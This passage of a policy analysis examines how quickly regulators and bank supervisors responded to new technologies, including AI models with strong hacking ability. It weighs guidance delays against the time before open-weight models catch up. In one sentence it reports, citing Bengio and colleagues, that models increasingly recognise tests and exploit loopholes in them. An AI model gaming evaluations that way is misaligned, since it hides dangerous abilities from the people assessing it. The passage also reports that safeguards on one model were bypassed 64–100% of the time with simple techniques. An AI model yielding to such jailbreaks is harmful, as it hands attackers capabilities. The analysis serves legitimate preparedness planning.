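Many of the 24 combinations of milestone and jurisdiction are right-censored, meaning that no rule had appeared by the end of the data. The median was never reached in the United States or Britain, so fewer than half of the six milestones had produced a rule and at least four were still open in each country. AlphaFold 2 was also still open in the other two jurisdictions. If each milestone counts separately, at least ten of the 24 combinations, or more than 40%, are censored.

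The study gives China a second median of 31 months, three times the first, from an analysis that merges milestones. It describes the EU's 62 months as an upper bound in one passage and a lower bound in another. Any single median from the study mostly reflects a choice about how to group the cases.

Some of the day counts also mix different endpoints. The study gives 258 days for China to enact its chatbot rules, but regulators signed them on day 222, and day 258 is when they began to apply. It dates the Chinese draft to roughly day 170, but the correct figure is 132. Its 373-day count for the EU ends at the political agreement, 188 days before adoption. Even with these corrections, China was much faster than the EU.

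A more serious problem is that some of the 24 combinations measure the same response. China's lags for ChatGPT and GPT-4 end with the same regulation, and the GPT-4 lag is shorter mainly because OpenAI released that model three and a half months later. Similarly, the Basel standard looked faster for Libra than for Bitcoin because Libra came later. The analyst acknowledges this effect for the AI Act. The study also counts the Commission's 2021 proposal as EU recognition of ChatGPT, 19 months before its release, although the proposal had no provisions for general-purpose models.

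The finding about existing law is plausible and fits Italy's order, but the study had few cases to test it on, and the French and German regulators are a counterexample. The study also counted AI regulation events, which rose from 0.15 a month to 1.00 after ChatGPT's release. Statistical tests could not show whether public attention caused the rise or whether laws, news and new models were all increasing together.

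The analyst compared these figures with those for older technologies. Federal regulation of aviation in the United States came 23 years after the first flight, and the country's communications regulator came 58 years after the first telephone patent. Civilian control of nuclear power took only four years, since the government had built the technology itself. The comparison, which makes the response to AI look quick, is uneven because it counts from an invention for aviation and from a finished product that millions of people could use for ChatGPT.

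### Speed and quality

These delays don't show whether a response was good. Cary Coglianese, an American scholar of regulation, distinguishes between what a regulator does, how firms behave afterwards, and whether the original problem shrinks, and he prefers to judge by the last. The delays describe only what the regulator does. The cases include some evidence of how firms behaved afterwards, such as OpenAI's new privacy notice, but almost none on whether people are safer.

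Quick advice can be wrong. CERT/CC, for example, had to withdraw its recommendation to replace processors. In the United States, agencies must generally publish a proposed rule and answer comments before making it final, but GAO notes that they can sometimes skip the proposal to save time. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking*, a later report than the 2009 study of the same title, says that agencies often invited comments on major rules issued without a proposal but did not always respond, and so "missed an opportunity to improve those rules".

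Rules written slowly can also be wrong. The Basel Committee spent nearly four years on its crypto standard, consulted three times, and reopened it 43 days before it was due to apply. The EU postponed the AI Act's main requirements six days before they were due. In both cases the subject changed while officials were writing, as stablecoins grew and general-purpose AI models arrived, so the extra time made the text more careful but also more out of date.

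Time helps most when somebody uses it to look for mistakes. Researchers broke two of NIST's candidate designs during its long contest, before any government depended on them. In GAO's 2009 sample, the White House office that reviews draft rules changed 10 of the 12 it examined, including the binding text of five. The changes may not all have been improvements. One let makers of dietary supplements keep reserve samples for two years instead of three, which is cheaper for them but not obviously better for their customers.

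Mistakes are also harder to correct in some instruments than in others. CERT/CC could correct its note on the web, but people who owned memory chips could not get a better defence against Rowhammer by downloading an update.

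## What this means for AI preparedness planning

A supervisor's letter about a dangerous AI model helps a bank only if the bank can act on it before criminals have a similar model. This adaptation window runs from the first demonstration of a capability until people who may misuse it can easily get it. Researchers have estimated the window for hacking ability, and their estimates can be used to judge whether the responses to Mythos came in time.

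### Adaptation buffers

The idea comes from Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member. Her *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) responds to people who want to keep dangerous models from terrorists indefinitely by tracking advanced chips, guarding model files and building in safeguards. Toner agrees that terrorists would try to use such models but thinks indefinite prevention would fail. The most capable model costs more to train every year, but once someone has reached a given level of ability, the cost of matching it falls fast. A task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a good gaming chip only a couple of years later.

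Toner compares this to an imaginary world in which building a nuclear bomb takes less and less uranium. At first, inspectors could watch a few large enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

She proposes treating the gap between the best models and the widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. Governments could use it to train the operators of power grids and hospitals, pay for defensive tools built with the best models, and plan how to recover from a large attack. Many useful measures involve no AI. For biological threats, her examples include screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment.

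Developers can lengthen a buffer by delaying the open release of a dangerous capability, and forecasters can do so by spotting it sooner, so that preparation starts before the first demonstration. Toner doubts that these measures would be enough if several threats arrived within a few years. She also says there would be no buffer if someone found a technique that suddenly made models already in public hands much better at hacking.

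### How long the window lasts

The window for hacking ability effectively closes when a developer releases an open-weight model as capable as the one that caused the alarm. Anyone can then download and run the model and modify it, including by removing its safeguards. The developer can no longer monitor users or withdraw the model.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published on 17 July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that leading open models were four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months for the open models of early and mid-2025. The institute gave open and closed models the same 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and the same simulated company networks. It then compared the release dates of open and closed models that performed about equally. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released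 in June, did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 from February, but on the simulated networks it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from the previous November.

The open models were also cheaper. A long attack on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

Other estimates are close. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also matched GLM-5.2's hacking ability to Claude Opus 4.6. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the gap in general ability has averaged four months since January 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a slightly longer Epoch AI estimate for hacking alone.

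AISI warned that its result did not predict when open models would match the unusually large jump that Mythos and GPT-5.5 made in April, but they matched it on schedule. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in December, reports that an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI equalled Claude Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June and Moonshot promised the weights by 4 November. The gap is 148 days, or just under five months.

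### The Mythos responses against the window

Four months from the Mythos announcement ended on 7 August (day 122), and seven months on 7 November (day 214). The table shows how many days each response had to spare, with a minus sign if it came too late. The last two rows use the lags from ChatGPT because no authority has yet adopted a new rule for banks in response to Mythos.

| Response | Day | To spare, if the window closes on day 122 | To spare, if it closes on day 214 |
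|---|---|---|---|
| APRA's letter | 23 | 99 | 191 |
| ECB's letter | 91 | 31 | 123 |
| Banks' plans due at the ECB | 207 | −85 | 7 |
| A rule as fast as China's on chatbots | 222 | −100 | −8 |
| A law as fast as the EU's AI Act | 561 | −439 | −347 |

The letters came in time on either estimate. The plans did so only on the longer estimate, with a week to spare, and even the fastest new rule in the six cases would have been too late on both. Binding orders under existing powers were faster than new rules. Italy restricted ChatGPT 120 days after its release, and the US government restricted Anthropic's newest models 66 days after the Mythos announcement.

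The window may have closed before day 207. On 14 August Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks to strengthen the safeguards, because the model was so good at exploiting flaws (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). That put the release at about day 143. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues write in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that models with abilities like those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Using simple techniques, they got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

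Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and gains if customers think open models are dangerous. Barry's index also supports a later date. It puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six or seven months earlier, which would be models older than Mythos if those months are counted from the August release. Both findings may be right, because Anthropic looked mainly at building exploits while the index averages many tests. By early November, when Moonshot was due to release the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, there was much less to dispute.

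A letter does not repair anything, so planners should add the time that firms need to act:

guidance lag + time to carry out the repairs ≤ adaptation window

A bank that needed 120 days to replace an unsupported system, and began on the day the ECB wrote to it, would finish on day 211. Moonshot had promised its weights by that day, and the date Z.ai had set for GLM-5.3 would have passed almost ten weeks earlier. A bank that began on the day of the announcement would finish before either date. Supervisors are not solely responsible for when banks start, since the largest American banks heard the warning on the first day and any bank could read the news.

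The window also doesn't end sharply on a single date. Attackers had been buying illegally resold access to closed models, so some had good tools before open models caught up. Developers can also change when the window ends. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported that Moonshot deliberately reduced its model's ability to write exploits before releasing the weights. The model still equalled Mythos 5 in AISI's tests.

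### Forecasting the next delay

Suppose in March 2027 a company announces an AI system that can impersonate any bank customer on a live video call. A bank that checks identities by video wants to know when its supervisor will publish advice. It can look at what happened in similar cases, which forecasters call a reference class.

The expected response time depends largely on the choice of class. The first guidance came 1 day after Spectre and 17 days after Mythos, where existing duties already covered the danger. It took longer for products that raised new legal questions, with 122 days for Libra, 604 for ChatGPT and 1,599 for Bitcoin. Banks already have a legal duty to identify their customers, so the video system belongs with Spectre and Mythos, and some authority will probably issue guidance within a few weeks.

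The bank's own supervisor may not be the first to respond, however. Eight financial authorities or groups of authorities wrote to firms about Mythos between day 17 and day 91, with a median of about day 41. These dates are a better guide for this bank, but they leave out supervisors that wrote nothing, and nobody has counted those. If there were four, the median would rise to about day 50, and one supervisor in three would have missed the window. A sensible forecast is that the supervisor's advice will take two weeks to three months, with a substantial chance that none will come.

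Unfinished cases matter more for binding rules, and the standard statistical way to include them is the Kaplan-Meier estimate, which Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958. It starts with every case waiting. Each time a case ends, it multiplies the share still waiting by the fraction of cases under observation that did not end at that point. An unfinished, or censored, case counts as under observation until its record stops, then drops out without changing the share.

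The six cases contain eight announcements, and five of them have led to a binding rule somewhere.

| Years since announcement | What happened | Cases under observation | Share still without a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | China adopts chatbot rules | 8 | 7/8 = 88% |
| 0.7 | Record for Mythos stops | 7 | 88% |
| 4.0 | EU adopts MiCA, after Libra | 6 | 88% × 5/6 = 73% |
| 5.1 | China bars banks from bitcoin | 5 | 73% × 4/5 = 58% |
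| 8.9 | Record for Spectre stops | 4 | 58% |
| 16.8 | EU adopts DORA, for the cloud | 3 | 58% × 2/3 = 39% |
| 21.8 | Record for SHA-1 stops | 2 | 39% |
| 31.6 | US orders agencies to adopt post-quantum encryption | 1 | 0% |

The median wait is 16.8 years, the point at which the share of cases still waiting falls below half. Leaving out the three unfinished cases would give a median of 5.1 years.

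Neither figure is very reliable. The usual 95% confidence interval for the share without a rule after 5.1 years runs from about 22% to about 95%. Counting the cloud case from the EBA's 2017 warning instead of the 2006 launch of AWS would lower the estimated median from 16.8 years to 5.1. The method also assumes that the unfinished cases will turn out like the others, but nobody seems to be drafting a rule on Spectre, so that case may never end. The cases are also not independent, because the same EU institutions wrote both MiCA and DORA.

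None of the eight announcements produced a new binding rule within 214 days. Eight cases is a small sample, and if the true chance of a new rule were 31%, eight announcements in a row would still produce none about one time in 20. But even the fastest agency in GAO's sample took more than a year to make a rule. A planner can therefore reasonably assume that no new rule will arrive before open models catch up.

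Planners also need to forecast the window, but forecasts of AI ability go out of date quickly. AISI cut its estimate of the doubling time for hacking tasks by about 40% between November 2025 and February 2026, and newer models then overtook even the revised trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

With that caution, defenders' window for the latest jump would close between 1 April and 1 July 2027, four to seven months after AISI published its finding on 1 December 2026 that two OpenAI models could take over a hardened network. It could close sooner, because AISI measures the gap from a model's release and OpenAI released the first of the two before December. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model AISI has tested, did not complete the institute's hardest network, so defenders still have some of that time left.

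### Early notice and its dependence on developers

If supervisors cannot make rules faster, they can try to start earlier. Developers could tell them about a dangerous capability before the public hears of it. The NSA had such notice of the AI-found cryptographic weaknesses, so its advice was ready at once. CERT/CC had no advance notice of Spectre and soon had to correct its instructions.

When developers give governments notice, however, they decide which governments to tell, when, and how much. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, at first gave European institutions no access to their restricted models. An open-weight developer in Beijing has little reason to brief a bank supervisor in Frankfurt. Giving notice also tempts a company to overstate or understate the danger of its product.

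A standing evaluator, a public body with staff and tests ready for the next model, reduces that dependence. AISI and CAISI are two examples, and the table shows how many days each took to respond after a model was announced.

| Model | Evaluator | Days to a result | Were the weights public by then? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | AISI | 6 | No, Anthropic keeps them private |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | 22 | Yes |
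| Kimi K3 | AISI and CAISI together | 7 | No, due four days later |
| GLM-5.3 | CAISI | 34 | Yes |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | AISI | 45 | Yes |

Kimi K3 was the only open model for which defenders had an official result before the weights were due. Moonshot announced it on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published between those dates, showed that the model's cyber capabilities were well below those of the best closed models. This reassuring result saved supervisors from issuing an unnecessary warning.

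Evaluators still rely on developers for access to closed models. In a 2024 survey of European AI experts, one participant complained that companies had promised the UK early access for testing and not given it. AISI had to begin testing with a weaker version of Mythos. Testing is also getting harder. Bengio and colleagues found that models more often recognise when they are in a test and exploit loopholes in it, so a dangerous ability may go undetected before release. Once an open-weight model is released, anyone can repeat the tests, but attackers have the model too.

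### Writing the guidance before the event

Supervisors can also write most of a letter in advance. New York's guidance on heightened cyber threats already works like this. NIST similarly published SHA-2 before the attack on SHA-1.

The ECB's letter did not specify how much testing euro area banks could skip when urgently fixing a flaw. A draft prepared in advance could have covered this, and a supervisor can settle it better before an emergency than during one. Such a draft could, for example, allow a bank to install a critical fix on systems exposed to the internet after one day of testing, provided it can reverse the change within an hour.

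Drafts are weaker on technical content, since no template would have told CERT/CC how Spectre worked.

The main objection to an early text is that it may entrench a mistake (the Collingridge dilemma). That risk is greatest for long texts negotiated by many parties, such as the AI Act and the Basel crypto standard. A two-page letter is easier to replace, and a supervisor can set it to lapse after six months unless someone renews it.

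### Triggers agreed in advance

An agency that has drafts ready must still decide when to send them. It can decide beforehand by making an if-then commitment, which names a capability and the action that follows once a model has it. AI companies already make such commitments about their own products. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, though most of the measures in them are voluntary.

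A bank supervisor could adopt the same form. It could announce, for example, that if an independent evaluator sees any model take over a simulated company network in at least three of ten attempts, banks must install critical fixes within three days and the supervisor will postpone routine inspections to free up bank staff. Mythos would have triggered this rule on day 6, whereas the ECB took until day 91 to write and postpone its questionnaire.

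The trigger has to refer to the first model of any kind, because a trigger that referred only to open-weight models would fire just as the window closed.

Agreeing early on how to measure AI risk would avoid a dispute when time is short. In June 2026 the leaders of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI was months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that infighting in Washington and industry confusion over how to measure AI risk were slowing preparations.

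But thresholds are easy to get wrong. Chance alone makes a test with ten attempts unreliable. If the threshold is three successes, a model that really succeeds 30% of the time will miss it in almost four out of ten such tests, while one that succeeds only 15% of the time will reach it in nearly one out of five. More attempts would help but would take more time and computing.

Regulators have often based thresholds on computing power because it is simple to measure, as in the AI Act and President Biden's order. But, as Toner argues, the first model with a given ability may need that much computation, while later models that match it need much less. A fixed threshold may therefore catch the first model and miss the later ones that criminals use.

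False alarms are the other difficulty. Suppose 200 models come out in the next few years and 10 of them cross a danger threshold. A good test flags nine of those 10 but also wrongly flags 10% of the other 190, so 19 of its 28 alarms are false. If every bank has to work through a weekend after each alarm, boards will soon stop listening. A trigger should therefore start with small steps, such as an alert or a meeting, and require a second test before anything more demanding.

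Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, raise a more basic objection. A risk threshold expresses how much harm a society will accept. Societies set acceptable levels of risk for nuclear power during the Cold War, and safety engineers still use them. Nobody has agreed on such levels for AI, and Khlaaf and West think the public should deliberate about them. A threshold that a company or a few officials choose in private lacks the authority of a public decision. This objection is strong against thresholds that decide whether a model may be released, but weaker against one that decides when a supervisor sends a letter, because a mistake there does little harm and affects mainly the banks.

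### Listing the powers already held

Authorities that act within the window mostly use existing laws, so each could keep a list of the powers those laws give it. The list would name the official who can use each power, the evidence needed, the shortest time it takes to act and how the action ends. For example, Italy's privacy regulator could note that its president, acting alone, may suspend a service's use of personal data, and that the order lapses unless the panel confirms it within a month.

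Such a list takes little work to make and would also show gaps in regulators' powers. With one, European supervisors might have noticed years before DORA that they had no power over cloud providers.

A list does not ensure that officials act, as the French and German regulators showed with ChatGPT, and it can encourage them to stretch a power beyond its purpose. The American export directive of June 2026 was fast, but it cut off foreign organisations that were using the models for defence. Each entry on the list should therefore record who else the measure would hurt.

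Regulators also need enough staff to use their powers. In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) asked European experts in mid-2024 what would keep the AI Act useful as technology changed. They used a Policy Delphi, a multi-round survey meant to bring out disagreement rather than remove it. Of the experts, 84% rated enough resources for enforcement important or very important, the highest share for any measure, compared with 78% for updates to the law and 61% for a definition of AI not tied to a particular technology. Four out of five disagreed with continuing to rely on industry self-regulation.

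Most of the experts (81%) thought it likely or very likely that AI would develop too fast over the next ten years for governments to keep up, and none thought it unlikely. One pointed out that the AI Act had taken years to draft and many people still considered it rushed. Another argued that regulation does not need to keep pace with every product, because it expresses the values to which new technology should adapt.

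Ojanen and colleagues invited 203 people to join the panel, and 29 took part. Only two or three of them were from industry, which makes the panel's verdict on self-regulation less surprising. After the survey, the EU postponed the Act's main requirements, which makes the pessimists look right.

### Revising on a schedule

Guidance can also go out of date. Singapore comes closest to revising its guidance routinely. It published a voluntary framework for AI governance in January 2019, a second edition a year later, a version for generative AI in May 2024 and one for AI agents in January 2026. The updates came at irregular intervals, from one year to more than four, but each new text could build on the last.

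A fixed review date has some advantages over waiting until a text is plainly wrong. Nobody has to admit a mistake to reopen the text, and firms know when to send their evidence. The Basel Committee had no such date for its crypto standard, and the review became a public argument between members.

How often supervisors should review guidance depends on its subject. A yearly review is enough for guidance on who in a bank is responsible for AI, but advice on how fast to repair software would be out of date well before then if open models catch up in four to seven months. However, a text that changes every quarter is expensive to follow, especially for small banks, and some firms will put off acting until the next version. Supervisors could keep stable principles in one document and put repair times in a short annex that they update whenever an evaluator reports a large jump in AI capabilities.

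### Measuring the lag

Few of these remedies have a record long enough to judge, and authorities rarely publish how long they took to respond. Liu proposes tracking the delay with regular indicators and divides it into the time before officials can see a change, the time before an institution responds, and the time before help reaches the people affected. Each part needs a measure of coverage as well as speed, because a regulator may respond quickly to the changes it sees but miss most of them.

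Liu's example is a warehouse operator that brings in robots. It would report the robots' operating hours, the hours people work on the same tasks, and accidents. A review would start if robot hours rose by more than 20% in a year while human hours on those tasks fell by more than 10%. Liu says these numbers are illustrative and untested. He would start with rough public data and revise the thresholds in the open, since waiting for complete data means waiting until the damage is visible.

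Bank supervisors could collect a similar set for AI-enabled attacks:

| Indicator | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Days from an evaluator's result to the supervisor's first text | How fast the authority responds |
| Share of banks that report their AI suppliers and repair times | How much the authority can see |
| Median days for banks to install a critical fix | Whether firms have changed |
| Months between the best closed and open models | How much time remains |

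The second indicator would start from a low base, since few of the authorities in the Cambridge survey collected such data.

People who know they are being measured will try to look good. Liu suggests auditable records, outside verification and regular changes to the thresholds. Response time is the easiest number for supervisors to improve, since an authority could cut it to a day by sending a letter with no substance. Repair time is harder to fake if inspectors check a sample of the banks' systems themselves.
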